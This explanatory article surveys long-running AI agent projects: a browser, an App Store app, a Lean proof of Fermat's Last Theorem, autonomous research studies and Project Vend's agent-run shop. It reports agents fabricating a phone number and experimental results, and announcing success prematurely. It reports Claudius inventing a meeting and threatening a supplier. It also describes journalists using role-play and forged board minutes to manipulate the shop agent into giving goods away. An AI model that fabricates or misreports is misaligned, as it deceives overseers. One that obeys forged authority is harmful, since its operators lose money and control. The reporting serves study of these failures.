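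Lin told Willison that Cursor never meant the browser to be usable and wanted to see how the agents behaved at scale. That explains why nobody finished it, but some of the problems came from how the agents worked. The agents had automatic checks. Rust, the programming language they used, rejects many kinds of faulty code, and the agents compared screenshots of pages with reference images. But Lin stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system, as agents dropped their own tasks and got in one another's way trying to fix it. Without the rule, Lin says, the number of errors stayed small and steady, but the code was rarely free of them and would have needed a final clean-up before release.

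Carlini, by contrast, had made the checks stricter. Sixteen agents can probably wait for a repair without losing much, but with hundreds, the waiting cancels most of the benefit of having so many.

The instructions caused problems that no such check would have caught. Lin's agents were told to implement the official web standards, and they worked in depth on features that hardly any site uses. An early version, built without JavaScript, could not be extended into a full browser because of its design. Lin blames the original specification for this. The agents also borrowed existing software for parts they were supposed to write, including a JavaScript engine that one agent brought in to avoid waiting for the others. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which solved that problem.

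A million lines of code is also a poor measure of progress. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) counted more than three million lines and scored their maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. The firm sells this kind of analysis, but Oliver Medhurst, an independent engineer who used to work at Mozilla, came to a similar view. He told The Register (*Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*) that two other new browser engines do much more with about a million lines each.

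### An app that passed Apple's review

For CRUX #1, the first in a planned series of open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to make an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They wanted a simple app because they were more interested in the publishing process than in the coding. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, write a privacy policy and put it online, fill in Apple's questionnaires, submit the app and deal with the reviewers.

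The researchers used a single agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, which can control a web browser and run for days. The agent had a virtual Mac with administrator rights and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers did two dry runs to find faults in the setup, stopping before submission to avoid wasting Apple's time.

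The researchers told the agent that it was being evaluated. An agent that gets an app into the App Store has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Telling the agent could spoil a test of honesty, because a model may behave better than usual when it knows it is being tested. The researchers also told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, though it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

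The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw, the agent's scaffold. For example, Apple blocks software from clicking through its two-factor login. The researchers had also agreed to approve the final release themselves. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that attributing the crash to the scaffold rather than the agent was a judgement call.

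The fifth intervention was the agent's fault, because it knew how to get access but had lost track of what it already had. During the long wait for Apple, it could not find the login details it had received earlier and asked for help. Once prompted, it found a key in a hidden folder and used it to keep checking the app's status without logging in.

When Apple's form required a telephone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for help, choosing a number reserved for use in fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers noticed only when they read the logs. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed, since an agent that loses marks for asking has a reason to guess. That would make the behavior easier to prevent, but it isn't reassuring, because many employers would also like an agent that rarely asks for help. The agent's inconsistency is also a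 problem, because somebody who had seen it ask about the login details might reasonably have expected it to ask about the phone number too.

The experiment cost about $1,000, of which development and submission took $25. Nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied. At first this cost $35 an hour, because each check meant sending the model a lot of text. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to smaller helper agents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the cost to $3 an hour. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could have cut the cost of waiting by about another factor of ten.

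The app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers approved it despite both flaws, so their approval is only a rough sign of quality. They also raised no substantial objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would handle a rejection.

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about the result four weeks before publishing it because they were worried about spam. Most of the set-up can be reused, so at $25 each, a spammer could build and submit a thousand apps for about $25,000, plus the cost of waiting for the reviews. The researchers advise app stores to prepare for thousands of submissions by agents. Even a low success rate would not remove the threat, because a spammer can tolerate many failures.

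### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The strictest automatic checker in these four projects is Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising the proof means writing out every step in a language Lean can check, including steps mathematicians skip as obvious and decades of earlier results the proof relies on. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to do this since 2024, and people expected it to take years.

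In August 2026, Claude produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic describes the work as largely autonomous, with dozens of agents running an unreleased model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, then offered only encouragement and occasional remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents generated about six billion tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts their cost at $300,000 at Fable 5.1's public price, though Anthropic presumably paid less.

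The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

Suppose theorem A follows from B and C. An agent can post all three statements and prove A assuming B and C, while other agents work on B and C. The platform marks A as proved only once B and C are proved. Any agent can see from the tree which statements still need work, so none has to remember the whole project. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

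This arrangement fails if B is false. Lean would reject every attempted proof of B without indicating that none could succeed, and the proof of A would be useless. The agents therefore usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account with extracts from the agents' reasoning, describes several errors caught this way. On the last day, one agent argued that a false lemma was true and approved it. Another agent calculated a case that the first had only argued about and found a counterexample before anyone had built on the lemma.

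At 10 p.m. on 17 August, Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, but it had checked each proof separately, so the matter was not quite settled. When a team member asked whether the whole theorem was formalised, an agent replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Lin's first browser agent, by contrast, had repeatedly announced success far too early.

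The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as one project. Two outside tools also checked the result, and one confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem. Buzzard compiled the code too and looked for cheating, since a bug in Lean could in principle let an agent "prove" anything. An agent listed every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and Buzzard inspected the hundred or so it found, which were harmless. According to The Next Web, Buzzard wrote on a personal blog that the formalisation faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to the mathematics. Buzzard still regards it as a big step towards formalising modern research automatically.

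### Whether automatic checking explains the successes

At first sight, the four projects suggest that agents do better when their work is checked more strictly. The proof project had the strictest checker and met its goal completely. The compiler had good tests and met most of its goal. The browser's agents could ignore their checks, and they produced a huge amount of code that few people would want to use.

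Agents got stuck on both the proof and the compiler even though automatic checks could detect their errors. Lean was checking the failed attempts at Fermat, and Carlini's tests were running when 16 agents got stuck on the kernel. The agents made progress again after someone found a way to divide the work into small parts that different agents could do and check separately. The comparison with GCC made this possible for the compiler, and the tree of statements made it possible for the proof.

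Anthropic describes a new multi-agent scaffold as well as the coordination platform, and the failed attempts at Fermat supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding standard filler. The Next Web therefore overstates the platform's role by treating it as the only thing that changed between failure and success. Lean's share of the credit is also hard to estimate, because nobody has tried the same project without it.

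Dividing the work isn't enough, as the browser shows, but not every job needs a strict checker. The iPhone app needed very little automatic checking, probably because the agent did the difficult part in 45 minutes and no other agents were building on its mistakes. Checking seems to matter most when a project is long and each piece depends on many others, because an error missed on the second day can spoil a week of work.

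Even a perfect proof checker doesn't guarantee that the proof files are easy to maintain or reuse. About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude what was wrong with the proof, and Claude listed many problems. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Several famous theorems appear only in the special cases that this proof needs, so other mathematicians can't simply reuse them.

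This doesn't make the proof less correct, but it keeps the code out of Mathlib, the shared library that most work in Lean depends on. Buzzard, who helps maintain Mathlib, says it does not currently accept reviews by AI, so people would have to read the 13 million lines of code first.

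## Agents given scientific research to do on their own

The agents that built the C compiler could check their code by running tests, and the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could check their proofs with Lean. Scientific research rarely has a check like that. A scientist has to decide which hypothesis is worth testing, whether an experiment settles it and when to give up, and no program can reliably judge whether those decisions are right. In three studies from the second half of 2026, agents made these decisions on their own.

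### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes CRUX #2, the successor to the iPhone app experiment. Most earlier tests of agents on AI research used one of two methods. Some set a task that a program can score, such as training a small model faster, which leaves out the hard decisions. Others sent agents' papers to conferences whose reviewers didn't know that an AI had written them. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also easily submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

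In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the main research question of a good paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then review the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether a language model's personality breaks down into separate traits that researchers can adjust by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The TabPFN paper, led from the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models can become less accurate without any outward sign when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that works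 without the correct answers and goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data merely look different. The method also had to use a feature specific to this type of model.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the app experiment. The agent had a virtual machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of model usage, separate credit for graphics processors and six days. The papers' authors helped set these budgets at a level they thought sufficient. The agent could get feedback from a helper that was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

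People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that kept crashing sessions, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were nearly unreadable. The extension and the rewrite could only have helped the agents, so they make a poor result more convincing. The bug may have hurt the agents, because each crash erased some of an agent's accumulated context. It caused 14 crashes in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, though both runs failed in similar ways.

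### Good engineering, rejected papers

The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas attempt, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN attempt, objected most to its central claim that no signal from inside the model could work. The agent had concluded this after trying a few such signals and finding that none worked. It instead proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data, beating two established methods, and 0.60 on real data.

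The practical work went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of processor time. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing folder and fixed it. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators on the project expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents were also more honest than expected. Seven of the 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results, but the agents dropped their most marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported or made up results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The logs showed one security lapse, in which an agent saved an access key in its code repository.

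Each attempt also contained minor findings that interested the reviewers. For example, the Personas agent found that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly in general, although training it narrowly on the answers themselves can.

### Five reasons for the failures

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs and identified five recurring failures.

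The agents had poor judgement about what counts as good research. Their opening ideas were reasonable and resembled the original authors' ideas, but they discarded them after tiny experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, so whenever it rejected an idea too hastily, it moved on to a duller one.

The agents also lacked creativity when a design had problems. Across 15 rounds of revision, the helper that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance. It raised several of the objections that the human reviewers later made, such as the hand-picked choice of traits. But it listed the fatal flaws among many small ones, and the agents treated them all alike, usually by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

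Neither agent backtracked far enough when its approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It spent the roughly 110 hours left before the original deadline on a paper arguing that its goal could not be achieved. It could have given the question to a helper that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely did this. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to decline, which may have encouraged a negative result.

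The agents managed time and money badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected its work again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents have a human sense of what fits into an hour because they learned from human writing. An agent can actually reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

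The agents stopped following instructions as the run went on. Only one used its paid review, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without reading them.

To test whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol, at its "ultra" reasoning setting, in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding and using a dataset with real shifts, but it made no novel contribution, and its experiments were too small to support strong conclusions. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses. Only a few hundred dollars remained when it started writing the paper.

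The study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. That preference probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the agents' AI reviewer had no competing paper of its own and didn't accept the drafts either. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Their collaborators disagreed about what went wrong, and some blamed faulty reasoning or fixation on an early idea instead of a lack of creativity.

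The models tested are a more important limitation. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and newer models have since come out. In pilot runs, Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off skimmed the literature and produced papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the reviewers, which suggests that better models would help to some extent.

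### A community of 936 research agents

CRUX #2 gave each question to one agent and its helpers. A much larger experiment tested whether agents would correct one another, as scientists do. For 12 weeks from mid-August 2026, 936 agents shared a chat system and a server for their papers. They wrote 936 studies. The subjects ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical research, according to בליזובסקי (2026) in *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים*. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, which runs a site for discussing papers, led the project and reported it in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*. Maier (2026) gives a detailed summary in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

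Thirty-five laboratories ran the agents. Human operators supplied the hardware, set the budgets and chose the research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. Most experiments trained or examined freely available language models of at most 14 billion parameters, which kept the experiments small enough for others to rerun. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

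Agents showed some good scientific habits that nobody had imposed on them. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own work before publishing it, making 32 corrections in all, often within hours of announcing a result. Agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Incentives may explain part of this, since an agent that gets equal credit for a failed hypothesis has little reason to disguise the failure.

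In the last week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as editor and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text, which helped keep the cost down but was a serious weakness. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the corrections openly described the limitation.

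The agents did much better when they looked at the code. When the referees ran out of credit and stopped work, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found that one program looked up the answer key, one prompt supplied the functions the model was meant to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that the test answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

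A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees evidently had some idea which problems were serious, but fixing only the major ones would have left many problems that overturned a main conclusion.

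Running code can show whether a number is right, but the agents often misunderstood what the number meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed, even though a small experiment can easily miss a real one. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Many agents also ran on the same family of models and missed the same things, so adding reviewers didn't necessarily add independent opinions.

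### How few of the ideas were new

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' but introduced far fewer novel concepts. The evidence for greater rigour is weaker than this suggests. In a blind comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 human preprints from the same months on a 10-point scale. The agent papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for keeping their claims in line with the evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first of the 35 laboratories, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones.

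The Gemini judges also read only the text. In a separate check by the project, all 21 configurations of text-only AI judges failed a simple test using papers with scrambled words. This is a good reason not to put much weight on a 0.39-point difference in either direction.

A second comparison, which counted specific contributions, produced a much larger gap. The agents' most popular topic was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The preprint compared 125 agent studies on this topic with 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or type of problem, against 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most agents went no further than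 diagnosing a problem in a test setup they had built themselves.

This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the conferences had already filtered out weaker human papers, while the agents' studies were unfiltered. The filtering could account for much of the gap. But Maier also describes a difference it doesn't explain, which is that when agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

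The community didn't make up for this. Chains of citations, in which one study builds on another, were no deeper than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring.

### How much structure agents need

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to keep agents from giving up on good ideas too soon. They used Station, a simulated research institute where six agents running on Claude, Gemini and GPT models choose their own research directions, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers in a shared archive. Each agent eventually leaves, and its successor can inherit its notes.

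Du and Chung added two mechanisms. A Supervisor agent requires every other agent to submit a research proposal and stick to it for a fixed period. The Supervisor almost never allows a change of direction, and it cannot run experiments or publish papers itself. Every 50 rounds, a procedure called Meta Reflection makes each agent consider, usually from a human researcher's point of view, whether its work is important and whether it is about to give up too early. In one case, an agent was studying how a game-playing AI represents walls. After a reflection, it applied the same analysis to boxes, which matter much more to planning because, unlike walls, they can be moved.

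The agents had to rediscover the findings of three papers selected for oral presentation at the ICLR conference. They got each paper's question and the experimental materials, but had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided each paper's results into about ten smaller findings, and a GPT-5.5 grader counted how many appeared with evidence in Station's final report.

| Paper's subject | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
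|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing AI | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Patterns in language models' outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The other two systems direct their research centrally. The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover versions that used three different models. All the systems had the same amount of experiment time.

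The papers were public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. This exposure can't explain most of Station's lead, because the other systems used the same models. Another reason for caution is that Chung co-wrote the planning paper, on which Station did best.

On that paper, removing both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection cut recovery from 75.8% to 57.9%. Without them, agents kept identifying new concepts inside the game-playing AI and were less likely to alter those concepts and see whether the AI's plans changed. Enforced persistence therefore seems to help. CRUX #2 had a similar rule that barred agents from writing for the first 48 hours but, unlike Station, it let a helper agent waive the rule by rating the exploration as sufficient.

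Even without the two mechanisms, Station recovered three times as much as the best rival, so most of its lead must come from something else, perhaps the mixture of models, the shared archive or the inherited notes. Du and Chung did not test these separately. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Ha (2026) also found that reliable research depends on how a system coordinates its agents as well as on the underlying model.

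Station did worst on the memory task, where agents had to train their own networks instead of examining one they were given. The agents often focused on making the networks remember more, which is easy to score, and neglected the paper's main question of how the networks remember and forget. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good.

Du and Chung also gave Station two questions that none of the chosen papers had answered. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a liking for cats, from apparently meaningless strings of numbers produced by another model. The agents found that the trait transfers best when training changes the model receiving it by a moderate amount, and human researchers reported the same result at around the same time. The agents also found a way to restore the transfer when it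 failed, which Du and Chung believe is new. People selected these findings from a much larger output, so the findings show that Station can make discoveries but not how often it does.

### Who judged the research

CRUX #2 and Station both gave agents a question from a strong paper, but CRUX #2 resulted in two rejections, while the average score in Station was 62.7%. Much of the difference may come from how the work was graded.

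| Study | Judge | What the judge assessed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUX #2 | The original papers' authors | A whole paper, as a conference submission | Only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI wrote them |
| 936 agents | Two Gemini models, for the comparison with preprints | A paper's text, on a 10-point scale | Text-only AI judges are unreliable |
| Station | GPT-5.5, with a blinded check by experts | The share of a paper's known findings that reappeared | Dull or misguided findings cost nothing |

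A report that lists seven of a paper's ten findings among 20 trivial ones would score 70% in Station, but a conference reviewer might reject it because the important findings are hard to pick out. Ratings by an author of the planning paper suggest how an expert would judge Station's other work. The author rated 24 research proposals that went beyond the paper's findings and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 because they dwelt on minor details.

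Expert judges have biases. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled theirs and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. An author grading an agent's answer to the question their own paper addressed could easily show the same biases. Replacing the experts with AI judges would not solve the problem, because AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings agreed with them much more strongly and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

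Agents can also judge research proposals. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a simulated city of about ten thousand agent researchers, where a panel of AI judges awards grants. The judge of boldness gave scores about 12 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the judges of method and value. The proposals may have been timid, or that judge may have been stricter. It is hard to know which without human ratings of the same proposals.

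### Why mathematics has gone so much better

While these agents struggled to write an acceptable paper, AI was solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics. *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026), covers two results from November. One is a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The other is an OpenAI preprint that puts the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4, so the work of multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers would grow as n to the power 2.25. The part checked in Lean covers only methods that never divide, though the preprint's theorem also allows division.

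People had posed both mathematical problems long before, and people also gave the CRUX agents their questions, so the ability to choose a big question can't explain the contrast. The CRUX agents made a good start on choosing hypotheses but had more trouble with the smaller choices that followed, such as which dataset to use or what to try after a failure.

How easily answers can be checked explains more. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a program can check a candidate answer in mathematics almost instantly and for almost nothing, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The agents' journal provides more direct evidence, since agents there refereed poorly when they read only the text and well when they examined the code.

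Discovery is still possible when results are slow to check. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in September that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. Critics in the article object to treating the AI as the discoverer, arguing that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools.

But the TabPFN task was partly checkable too. The agent could measure how well each alarm worked, and the measurements correctly showed that its attempts were failing. The agent then changed its goal from building an alarm to arguing that nobody could build one. An agent trying to prove a theorem in Lean can't do this, because failed proofs don't amount to a result and Lean won't accept a proof of something easier in place of the theorem. In open-ended research, an agent can nearly always find a smaller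 claim it can defend. The CRUX agents' growing caveats, Station's streetlight effect and the many diagnoses without remedies among the 936 studies all fit this pattern.

Agents therefore seem to fall short mainly in judging which results are worth having. They need that judgement less when their work is tested by a strict checker, because somebody has already decided what counts as success. This is an interpretation, as none of the three studies varied how checkable the results were while keeping the research question the same.

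Mathematics also includes work that no checker can assess. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis exists only in Lean, and nobody yet understands it. The mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman have proposed a public collaboration to make it readable and to study the new mathematics it contains. That work will require deciding which of the proof's ideas matter, and the agents in CRUX #2 were bad at decisions of that kind.

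How much this weakness slows AI research depends on how much of the work can be checked. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If agents do half of a project a hundred times faster and the other half at the old speed, the project takes just over half as long as before. If they speed up 95% of it by the same factor, it takes about 6% as long. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended.

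## Agents running real and simulated shops

Since 2025, Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, has put agents in charge of real and simulated businesses to see whether they can make a profit. Profit is a simple test of success, which scientific research lacks.

### The office fridge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first real shop, which ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The shopkeeper, an agent nicknamed Claudius that ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, was instructed to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack.

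Claudius also had an email tool for ordering stock and hiring people to restock the fridge, but the tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its staff did the physical work.

Claudius was good at finding products. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It also refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But it handled money badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind, although the six cans cost $15 online. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist.

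The largest loss began with an employee's joke request for a tungsten cube. Other employees wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It bought a lot of them and offered them for less than it had paid.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

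On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

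Claudius recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting that never happened, in which security explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode, but deceptive parts of the set-up may have contributed. For instance, Claudius had been told that it was using email when its messages went through Slack.

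### A manager, a merchandiser and a checklist

Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed almost everything at once, as described in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on phase two. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It got a database of customers and orders, a stock list showing what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

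Claudius also got a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and was supposed to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. In one message, Cash reported that the shop was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, although Cash's own figures gave a gap of $12,350.80. The two agents also sometimes talked through the night about "eternal transcendence".

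Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its CEO, an agent called Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was ill-suited to correct them. Clothius, an agent that designed custom clothing and other merchandise, helped more because it had a separate job. It even sold some tungsten cubes at a profit, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine.

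One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both became realistic.

People still had to step in when the agents made bad decisions. Both were ready to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. When someone reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also misunderstood a vote on the CEO's name and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected CEO, so the project's overseers had to put Cash back in charge.

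### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic's employees were tiring of these tricks by late 2025, so the company offered the shop to *The Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after it, describes the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached and had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it, recorded its contents and relied on colleagues to pay.

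The first version of Claudius, the agent running the vending machine, used Sonnet 3.7. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that it started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase. It followed its rules strictly while only a few people were in the Slack channel. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then accused Claudius of breaking an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius cut every price to zero.

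Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. The PlayStation cost far more than $80, so a person presumably had to let that order through. Claudius ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

After a week, the Journal switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices. Long then produced a forged company document and forged board minutes that suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed on the news, Cash eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

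Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, filled up. Anthropic also noted that this model had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use. Neither explanation accounts for the forgery, because the agents had no reliable way to tell who could give them orders, and a larger context window would not have fixed that. A checkout system that refused to set prices below cost without Andon Labs' approval would have prevented much of the damage, however persuasive the document was.

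### Luna's store in San Francisco

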